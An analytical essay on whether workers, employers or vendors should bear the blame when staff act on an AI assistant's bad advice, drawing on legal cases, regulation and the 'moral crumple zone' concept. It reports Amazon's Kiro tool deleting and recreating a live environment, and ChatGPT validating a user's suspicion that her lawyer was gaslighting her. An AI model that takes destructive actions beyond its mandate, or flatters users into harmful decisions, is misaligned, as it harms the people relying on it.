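Operators are not always blamed when an automated system fails. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its display led technicians to think it had not delivered a dose, so they gave another. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault, and that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction unless a patient reported pain. This suggests that the people most at risk of unfair blame are workers with limited control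 whose cases become public before anyone investigates.

Elish's cases suggest four conditions for calling a worker who follows an assistant's advice a crumple zone, though she does not list them herself. The worker has limited knowledge to judge the answer, limited time to check it, and limited power to refuse it, and the organisation gains from describing the result as human error.

Suppose an insurer gives its claims handlers an AI assistant that recommends whether to pay each claim but gives no reasons. One handler has to process 90 claims a day and must write to her supervisor whenever she goes against a recommendation. The assistant misreads an exclusion, and she follows its advice and unlawfully rejects dozens of valid claims. The insurer tells the regulator that a trained employee approved every decision. That is true, but it draws attention away from the assistant and the workload,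 and the handler takes blame for choices that were mostly the insurer's.

Her colleague handles five complex claims a day with the policy open in front of him, and he can overrule the assistant without asking anyone. One recommendation comes with a warning that the exclusion changed last month and that the assistant may be using the old version. He approves it anyway, without checking. The insurer may gain just as much from calling this human error, but here the description is accurate, because he had the knowledge, time and power to refuse. An organisation's interest in blaming a worker is a reason to examine its account closely, but it does not by itself make the account false.

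Most cases fall between these two. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with earlier industrial disasters, gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends drugs the patient should not have. People then blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the error. A nurse who has the patient's chart and ten minutes to read it deserves some of that blame, but much less if those ten minutes have to cover recommendations for a whole ward. Meta's remark that its engineer might have "known better" addresses only the first condition, knowledge, and leaves even that uncertain.

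### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour outage in mid-December 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool, make changes to the system that failed. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Because Kiro made changes rather than only giving advice, the case is a poor guide to how carefully a worker should read an AI's answer. It better illustrates how a company explains a failure that involved both its employee and its AI product.

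Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error". It told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In a public reply, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account) and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same fault. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also denied the newspaper's report of a second incident affecting AWS.

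Amazon's point about other tools is fairly good, because an account that can delete a live system is dangerous whoever uses it, and an ordinary script could have done the same damage. Gizmodo replied that although a person could have made this error, an AI agent did. The cases also differ because an engineer who writes a script to delete a system has chosen to delete it, whereas here, if the newspaper's sources are right, the tool made that choice. The outage probably required both Kiro's choice and the excessive permissions, so Amazon goes too far in calling it "not AI error".

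Even if Amazon is right about the software, the engineer may not have been at fault, because Amazon's public reply does not identify who misconfigured the role. "User error" is fair if the engineer did it, but not if an administrator did it or the role came that way by default. Employees told the Financial Times that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people running them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. That change does not prove the company was at fault, but no individual engineer could have imposed such a check on everyone else.

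Both sides had reasons to tell the story as they did. Amazon sells Kiro to outside customers and, according to employees, wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Some employees doubted the tools' value, and Gizmodo reports that engineers would have preferred rival products.

The argument resumed in March, when Amazon's e-commerce business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that the reference to AI had disappeared from the note before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI. It still blamed a "user error", but conceded that its own systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should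 have.

On the published facts, the engineer in the December outage is at most a partial crumple zone. The engineer may not have known how much the account could do, and Amazon benefits from calling the outage "user error". But there is no report of time pressure, and nothing suggests that the engineer had to let Kiro work unsupervised.

### Objections to the idea

Calling someone a crumple zone implies that they received too much blame, but it doesn't specify how much they deserved. Elish presents the concept as a provocation to rethink how people assign responsibility, and later work gets somewhat closer to a formula for doing so. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI systems at work. The researchers compared who made each decision with who had to answer for it, and they use the term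 "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers answer for outcomes that the system largely decided. In the clearest example, software approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain refusals that they did not understand and could do little to change.

Their aim is to improve the design of workplace systems, but the comparison also suggests that a worker's share of the blame should fall as authority moves to the system. It does not establish how far that share should fall. To apply this rule, an investigator needs to know what the worker saw. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with drone swarms in emergencies, proposes logs that record both an operator's decision and what the operator could see when approving it. An employer could do the same with an AI assistant by keeping each answer as the worker saw it, including any sources and warnings.

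The concept may also excuse real carelessness. Elish's hardest case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. But the safety driver, whose job was to watch and take over in an emergency, may have been streaming a television show. Elish questions whether it was reasonable to give anyone that job, since people are bad at suddenly taking over after long periods of monitoring. That is a fair criticism of Uber, but it would not excuse a driver who was watching television.

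*Unsafe at any AUC* applies the term "moral crumple zone" whether or not the operator could have helped to avoid the failure. Even a reckless worker then counts as a crumple zone, so the term no longer separates unfair blame from fair blame. Elish's original definition is better because it requires that the worker had limited control. It also allows for a careless worker who still receives more than a fair share of the blame, which is roughly how the Kemeny Commission saw the operators at Three Mile Island. Being too lenient with workers may not be the main danger anyway, since people in the experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) shifted responsibility towards the human in a human-AI team.

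The most important objection in the case of advice is that a worker who can refuse it has some control. The pilots of Flight 447 had about four minutes to act, but an office worker often has an afternoon and can decline to follow an answer. This objection is decisive in some jobs. A radiologist told Lee and colleagues that humans "make the final call", and the clinicians in the study treated overruling the software as normal work. A clinician in that position who follows bad advice has only a weak claim to be a crumple zone.

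Refusing was harder for the people in management jobs. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Refusal was still possible. A worker at a chain described colleagues drifting back to their own methods between visits from someone who checked that they were following the scheduling system. The study is small, covers only the workers' side, and did not examine violations. It does show that workers can have a formal right to refuse that their employer makes hard to use.

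A worker also needs some basis for refusing the AI's advice. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* links crumple zones to rubber-stamp human approval, and gives the example of an operator who is blamed for approving a triage category they had no means of checking. The same problem could arise when companies try to fix accountability by naming a person. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog post, describes guidance from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group that tells organisations to name a human accountable for every decision. The guidance also says that responsibility should remain shared among developers, deployers and others, but naming a person is much easier than making shared responsibility work.

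Amazon's plan to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes gives them a real veto if they have time to read each change and can reject it without having to justify the delay. But if they have to approve dozens a day to keep releases on schedule, they will be in much the same position as the claims handler with 90 claims.

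## The case for holding the employer responsible

The argument for holding employers responsible begins with their greater control over the work. In the example of the 90 daily claims, the insurer set the terms of the work, and the handler could decide only whether to accept each recommendation.

### What the employer controls

An employer that supplies an AI assistant usually decides which product to buy, which company documents it can use, what standing instructions and permissions it has, and how much time staff have to check its answers. The employer can also test the assistant before staff rely on it, train them to use it, and withdraw it if it proves unreliable. A worker can do little of this. If the assistant gives payroll clerks the wrong deadline for a tax form, each clerk can at best catch the error in one conversation, while the employer can correct it for the whole office.

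The employer also keeps most of the gain, since a clerk who handles twice as many forms with an assistant rarely earns twice the salary. When California was considering a law on AI and liability, the advocacy group California Initiative for Technology and Democracy argued that "those who reap the benefits of AI must also accept the risks". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), adds that organisations that expect to pay for harm have a financial reason to test their systems and watch for problems. The committee offered no data for this, but it is more plausible for an employer than for a worker, who could not pay for a testing programme. A company can also insure itself against a £60,000 claim, which a clerk might have to sell her home to pay.

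These arguments are weaker when the worker brought in the AI assistant. An employer that banned a tool and enforced the ban did not choose it or set it up. But the employer still set the workload and may have profited from the faster work without asking how staff managed it.

What responsibility means in practice depends on which rule the worker broke. If the mistake breaches a customer's contract with the employer, the employer is normally the party in breach. Regulators' fines also often fall on the organisation, as Meta's €91 million fine did. However, a professional body can discipline the individual licence holder. If the worker broke only a company policy, there may be no outsider to compensate, so holding the employer responsible mostly means that it should not punish the worker.

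### From the worker's mistake to the employer's bill

An outsider who relies on vicarious liability must prove that the worker committed a wrong, that the worker was an employee or in a similar position, and that the wrong was closely connected with the job.

Conduct can still be connected with a worker's job even if the employer has forbidden it. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus, although his company had told its drivers in writing not to. The company was still liable because the driver was doing his job, though badly. An accountant who uses a forbidden chatbot to prepare a client's tax return is in much the same position, and the firm will struggle to convince the client that the accountant was acting outside the job.

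The employer's liability stops when the worker is no longer doing the employer's work. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court decided that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had published the payroll details of almost 100,000 colleagues. His job had given him the data, but he published it out of a grudge. A worker who uses the office AI assistant to do a friend's taxes at the weekend would presumably also be acting outside the job. Most workers who follow bad advice are well within this limit, because they asked for it to get their work done.

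Because vicarious liability requires a wrong by the worker, it is oddly harder to establish when the employer's own AI assistant gave the worker a good excuse. Suppose a travel agency tells its clerks to answer visa questions from an in-house assistant and gives them no other source. The assistant wrongly says that a customer needs no visa, the clerk passes this on, and the airline turns the customer away. If the clerk behaved reasonably, she committed no wrong for which the agency could be vicariously liable.

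A direct negligence claim covers most of that gap. The customer can argue that the agency itself was careless because it never tested the assistant on visa rules, ignored earlier complaints, or left its clerks with no way to check the assistant's advice. This claim does not require the clerk to be at fault, but if she was careless too, the customer can make both claims.

An employer that compensates the customer can still discipline the worker, subject to the law on unfair dismissal. English law even allows an employer to reclaim the damages from a careless employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver ran over his father, who worked for the same company, and the House of Lords held that the driver had to reimburse the company for the compensation it owed. The company's insurers initiated the claim, and British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless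 there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

California takes nearly the opposite approach. Its Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by doing their job or obeying the employer's directions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that the directions were unlawful. It is unsettled whether an in-house AI assistant's answer counts as the employer's direction, but a clerk whose manager had told her to follow the assistant would have a decent argument that it does. The rule covers only her financial losses and does not guarantee that she keeps her job.

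### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its own chatbot involved a customer. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, which barred such requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but did not get the discount. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words".

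Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, according to the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, thought the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" and called this "a remarkable submission". The California committee's analysis attributes the phrase "a separate legal entity" to Air Canada, but it is Rivers's paraphrase of the airline's argument.

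Rivers treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and that it was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's answer. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and tribunal fees.

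The decision has limited weight as a precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a discussion group on the law of obligations, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers found the airline careless without learning how it had tested the system. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, and a company that showed the tribunal a clear disclaimer might do better. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, is more positive and describes the ruling as a milestone, though an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

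The same reasoning may not help a worker misled by an in-house assistant, because Rivers based the duty of care on the relationship between a service provider and a consumer, and a worker is not the employer's customer. But the test he applied comes from *Queen v. Cognos* (1993), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held a company liable for misleading an applicant about the job. Employers can therefore owe this duty to people they hire, at least during the interview.

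Negligent misrepresentation would also give a worker only damages for a loss, such as a fine she had to pay herself. It is not a defence to a disciplinary charge, where Rivers's point about double-checking is more useful. The buyer whose company assistant misstated the gift limit can ask why she should have known that the policy page was right and the assistant wrong. Her employer has better answers than Air Canada had, because it pays her partly to check things, may have trained her on the policy, and can tell staff in advance which source prevails. If it did none of this, Rivers's reasoning fits her case about as well as it fitted Moffatt's.

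### New York City's chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City released a chatbot to help business owners check local rules, but it gave them wrong answers about the law. Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, tested it in 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot's answers would have led businesses to take a cut of their employees' tips, which is illegal. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law prohibits, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

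City officials had seen the risk. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, mentioned the Air Canada case on a panel and said, "That can't happen to government", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). When the errors became public, the city pointed to its disclaimer. A spokesperson said the site encouraged users to check answers against the links provided and not to treat them as professional advice, according to Engadget's *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024). The city soon added another warning, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

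Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down.

The business owners did not work for the city, so the case does not bear directly on discipline. The journalists' tests also could not show whether any business had acted on a wrong answer. The case is more relevant to direct negligence. In spring 2024 journalists published evidence that the city's chatbot was encouraging people to break the law, and the city kept it running for almost two more years. An employer that left an internal assistant online despite similar evidence could hardly blame the next worker who believed it. A general disclaimer would help the employer only a little, because the employer, like the city, would know of specific topics the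 assistant had gotten wrong.

### Rules that place duties on employers

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed duties for organisations that use AI. Article 26 covers deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, managing staff and assessing people's creditworthiness. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

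This requirement overlaps with the conditions that make a worker a moral crumple zone. Suppose a bank clerk must approve a loan-scoring system's refusals, but she does not understand the system and is not allowed to overrule it. She lacks the competence and authority that Article 26 requires, so the bank would be in breach whether or not she made a mistake. The article does not mention time to check decisions, although a quota of 90 a day might count as a lack of support.

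No employer can be in breach of Article 26 yet, because it does not yet apply. The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems for effective human oversight, will apply from the same dates. Even then, an ordinary office assistant that answers questions about tax deadlines or gift limits will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

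Article 26 mainly protects people a system helps to judge, such as loan applicants, and only indirectly protects the workers who operate it. Employers will have to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, but that duty concerns workers who are "subject to" the system, such as those whose shifts it sets, more than workers who take its advice.

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies and covers ordinary assistants. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account what staff already know and how they will use the system. Legislators softened this duty in July 2026, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. Under the new text, employers need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The original text required employers to ensure a sufficient level of literacy only "to their best extent",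 so *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary on an independent website about the Act, overstates the change when it describes it as one from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Article 4 does not protect a worker from discipline or entitle a customer to compensation, but it does give the worker an argument, because an employer that has done nothing about training is in breach of the Act and poorly placed to punish staff for trusting an assistant.

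Utah has a much shorter rule in force, which the state legislature amended in 2026. The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bars a defendant accused of breaking a consumer law from arguing as a defence that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the act or helped in the violation. The rule covers only the statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. It protects customers but not workers, since its wording is not limited to companies. Its counterpart in criminal law, the Utah Code's *Commission of offense with aid of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), provides that a person can be guilty of an offence committed with an AI system's help, so a worker who commits an offence on an assistant's advice could face prosecution.

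California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to civil claims more generally. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, feared that an early version would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The final text lets them present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The law removes only one defense, and the injured party still has to prove the rest of the case, so the law firm Baker Botts overstates its effect in concluding that accountability "shifts to those who built, modified, or deployed" the systems. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used that defense successfully.

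AB 316 will rarely matter when a worker follows bad advice, since a human took the final step and nobody could plausibly claim that the AI acted alone. Where it does apply, it helps the injured party, who may be a customer. It does not protect the worker, because the worker also "used" the AI and the employer may still present evidence of the worker's own fault. Nor does it set rules for dividing a loss, which a separate Colorado law covers.

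Financial regulators have mostly relied on rules that predate AI assistants. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations for firms that use AI agents in November 2026. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that regulatory obligations remain with the firm and its senior managers. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager answers for a defined part of the business, and the FCA can penalise one who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, found the regime still robust for the less autonomous uses of AI. Those would include most advice to staff.

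FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, takes a similar position. Its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, and firms remain responsible for compliance when they use generative AI, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

A firm may still not know exactly what its regulator wants. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the FCA's recent findings on good and poor practice do little to clarify what it expects. These regimes exist to protect customers and markets. Their focus on managers may help an ordinary employee in practice, but the FCA's conduct rules also require most staff at these firms to act with due skill and care. An adviser who passes on an AI assistant's bad answer could therefore face action from the regulator as well as the employer.

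### Models that employers cannot inspect

Most employers buy or rent their AI assistants. These employers cannot see how the vendor trained the model, can rarely explain why it gave a particular answer, and may not notice when the vendor changes it. An employer that tests an assistant carefully in March may be relying on a different model in April.

Even good testing misses rare errors. If an assistant gets one question in 500 wrong, at random, a test of 100 questions has about an 82% chance (0.998^100) of finding no errors. If staff ask the assistant 2,000 questions a day, they will get about four wrong answers. It seems harsh to call the employer careless for failing to predict which answers will be wrong.

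But an employer can do a lot to prevent bad advice without looking inside the model. It knows which questions its staff ask, and it can often find the right answers more easily than the vendor can. It can test the assistant on those questions, repeat the tests after updates, and block topics the assistant handles badly. Article 26 likewise requires deployers to act on risks without requiring them to examine the model. They must suspend a high-risk system and alert the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Covington's *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms’ use of GenAI* (2025) reports that American brokerage firms must find suitable ways to identify and reduce the risks of AI from outside vendors. The FCA has also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O’Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns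 about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026).

Employers are liable for a worker's mistakes even though they cannot inspect the worker's mind. This vicarious liability rests largely on the fact that the worker was doing the employer's business. Someone who accepts that reasoning for human mistakes has grounds to extend it to an AI assistant's mistakes, although the law has not done so. An employer's inability to inspect the assistant's reasoning is therefore a good defence against a charge of carelessness, but a weak answer to the moral claim that whoever profits from a tool should bear the losses it causes.

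The moral claim is weaker when the employer is small. A café owner who pays £20 a month for an assistant has nobody to test it, and may have bought it because she could not afford an accountant or a lawyer. She still sets the pace of work and keeps any profit. But the vendor knows far more than she does about how often the assistant is wrong, and she may recover little or nothing from the vendor under their contract.

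## The case for holding the vendor responsible

The main reason to hold the vendor responsible for bad advice is that it can find out how often its assistant gets tax questions wrong and correct the problem. A café owner who rents the assistant for £20 a month can do neither. An employer can block a topic or tell its clerks to double-check every deadline, but usually only the vendor can retrain the model or redesign the product to show a source for each deadline.

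The vendor may also be the only party that can see that many companies have the same problem. Suppose an assistant gives last year's filing deadline to payroll clerks at 4,000 companies. Each company sees one late form and blames its clerk for carelessness. If many customers complain, the vendor can see that the clerks all received the same wrong date. Correcting it once protects everyone who asks afterwards, whereas disciplining a clerk protects nobody at other companies.

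This argument assumes that the vendor learns about the errors. In a complaint against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the American insurer Nippon Life (2026) alleges that OpenAI tracks how people use the chatbot and has human reviewers check its answers for accuracy. But vendors often promise business customers more privacy, so the vendor may never learn of an office assistant's error unless someone reports it. Fixing an error is also less certain than in ordinary software, because a retrained model may still give the wrong deadline when a clerk words the question differently. Still, a vendor that sells an assistant for payroll work can test it on payroll questions before selling it.

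Product liability law grew out of a similar argument. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand as she put it in a restaurant refrigerator. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued in a separate opinion that the manufacturer should pay even without proof of carelessness, because it could anticipate and prevent such hazards and the public could not. Two differences make cases against AI vendors harder. A clerk can look up a deadline, but the waitress had no way to inspect the glass. She was also physically injured, while bad office advice usually just costs money.

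### Suing a vendor over bad advice

Suppose the payroll clerk files the form late because the assistant gave her the wrong deadline. Her employer pays a £5,000 penalty and wants to recover it from the vendor. The contract between them may limit or exclude the claim. If it does not, the employer could try claiming for negligence, misrepresentation, defective design or failure to warn.

In a negligence claim, one wrong answer does not prove that the vendor was careless, because even a well-tested assistant makes some mistakes. The employer needs more specific evidence, such as proof that the vendor ignored earlier complaints about the same deadline. It must also show that the clerk would have filed on time if the assistant had given the right date or no date.

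The duty of care is often the biggest obstacle. English and American courts readily accept a duty not to injure people or damage their property, but are much more reluctant when the loss is purely financial, partly because one careless statement can cost a great many people money.

Negligent misrepresentation, the basis of Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, is the main exception because it exists for people who lose money by relying on careless statements. Besides carelessness and reasonable reliance, many American courts require that the vendor meant the information to guide a limited group of people in their business. A tax assistant's paying customers fit that description far better than a free general chatbot's users.

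A disclaimer can defeat a claim for negligent advice. The House of Lords established this kind of liability in English law in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), but the claimant lost because the bank had vouched for a company's finances "without responsibility". A vendor that tells users to check important answers will argue that its warning has the same effect.

A design defect claim is more about the product than the vendor's conduct. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Here the alternative might be an assistant that links each deadline to the tax authority's website or asks which tax year the clerk means. The employer would have to show that this design was practical and would have prevented the mistake.

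A product liability claim against the vendor would also require persuading the court that the assistant is a product and not just a source of information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not apply to the ideas in a book. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass, and it suggested that faulty software might count as a product too.

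An AI assistant answers in prose, as a book does, but a clerk who asks it for one date and types that date into a calendar is using it more like a chart. In 2025, in a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over defects in a chatbot app to proceed, but not claims over the ideas or expressions in it. Under that distinction, a missing link to a source looks like a product defect, but it is much less clear whether a wrong date is one.

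To win a claim for failure to warn, the employer must show that the vendor knew or should have known of a risk and did not adequately warn about it, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the loss. Most assistants already carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. The claim is stronger if the vendor knew of a particular weakness, for instance that the assistant often confused two tax years, and did not disclose it. The employer must still show that the clerk would have acted on a better warning, which is hard if she ignored the existing one.

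The employer's £5,000 loss would still be a problem for the two product claims, because American product liability law generally excludes purely financial losses. A claim for physical injury avoids this problem, since that is the kind of harm the law was made for. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. His case still shares the problem of causation, because he also chose to act on the advice.

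If the clerk loses her job, her claim against the vendor is weaker than her employer's. Her loss is also financial, she probably has no contract with the vendor, and the vendor can argue that her employer caused the loss by dismissing her.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and settles one of the American arguments by treating software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The developer is strictly liable for defects, like any other manufacturer. The new rules cover only products that reach the market or first go into use after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Older assistants stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies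 them, and a large software update can count as a substantial modification.

Only human beings can claim, although others may sue on their behalf or take over their claims. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work.

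These limits rule out most of what bad workplace advice costs:

- **An employer's financial loss:** not covered. A company is not a natural person, and the preamble says that "pure economic loss" does not trigger liability by itself. The café owner is a natural person if she trades in her own name, but she could not recover lost profits either.
- **A regulatory fine:** not covered, whether the employer or the worker pays it, because a fine is also a purely financial loss.
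- **A worker's lost job:** not covered. Lost income counts only when it results from a harm on the list, such as an injury that keeps someone off work.

A dismissed worker who developed medically recognised depression might try to claim for the illness. She would have to show that the assistant was unsafe, not merely wrong, and that its answer caused her illness even though her employer decided to dismiss her. All these people can still use national contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

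The directive is much more useful when workplace advice leads to physical harm. Suppose a technician asks an assistant how to shut down a machine safely, follows the incorrect steps it gives, and a visiting contractor loses a finger. If the assistant was defective, the contractor can claim from the vendor, and the technician's mistake does not reduce the amount, though national law may let the vendor recover part of it from others at fault. If the technician is injured instead, her own carelessness can reduce her compensation. The vendor cannot limit by contract what it owes an injured person, and a warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

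The contractor must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume what he cannot prove, provided he shows it is likely. He does not have to explain how the model works. The vendor can rebut the presumption or escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

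Any claim about advice faces another difficulty, because the preamble says that information is not a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

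A vendor could compare the technician's assistant to the newspaper and its answer to the horseradish column. I think the comparison is weaker than it looks.

A newspaper only prints text that a person wrote, whereas an assistant generates its answer with software the vendor designed. Under the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The courts will have to decide whether an assistant is more like a newspaper or such a product.

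In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people who had to prove fault under national law to obtain evidence and prove causation. It dropped the proposal in February 2025, according to Lexis+'s *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)*. The withdrawal made little difference to misled workers and their employers, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which an AI system had only given advice and a human had then acted on it. The Commission thought claimants could trace that kind of damage to the human without special help.

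### Bills in the US Congress

Two Senate bills from 2025 would change developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would class AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. The RISE Act, from the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from civil claims over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish technical details of their models and disclose known weaknesses.

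The RISE Act would therefore leave a careless accountant's firm to pay the damages alone, but it would not affect the payroll clerk, who is not that kind of professional. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025. After Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026, the National Law Review still described liability for AI tools as an open question. Frontier-safety laws such as California's SB 53 do not resolve that question, because they target catastrophic risks, like an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, not ordinary bad advice.

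### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Graciela Dela Torre had claimed disability benefits under her employer's insurance policy with Nippon Life. In January 2024 she settled a lawsuit over them and gave up any further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he said she could not. According to Nippon, she then uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered yes, and she fired her lawyers and used it to draft a motion to reopen the case. The court refused, but she added Nippon to a second lawsuit and filed dozens of further documents, one of which cited a decision that Nippon says does not exist.

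Nippon accuses OpenAI of tortious interference with a contract, which means intentionally and unjustifiably inducing someone to break it. Nippon also claims that OpenAI helped Dela Torre abuse the court process and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a person and does not practise law, that users agree not to substitute its answers for professional advice, and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT's help. "Whether she made appropriate arguments is a question of her actions," it said, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge and intent that interference with a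 contract requires.

Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model. It also alleged that OpenAI knew about the conversations through its monitoring. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT's usefulness in legal work while describing it as a program that predicts words. The two claims are compatible, since a tool can be useful without intending anything. But the more a vendor promotes an assistant for legal work, the harder it is to call users unreasonable for relying on it.

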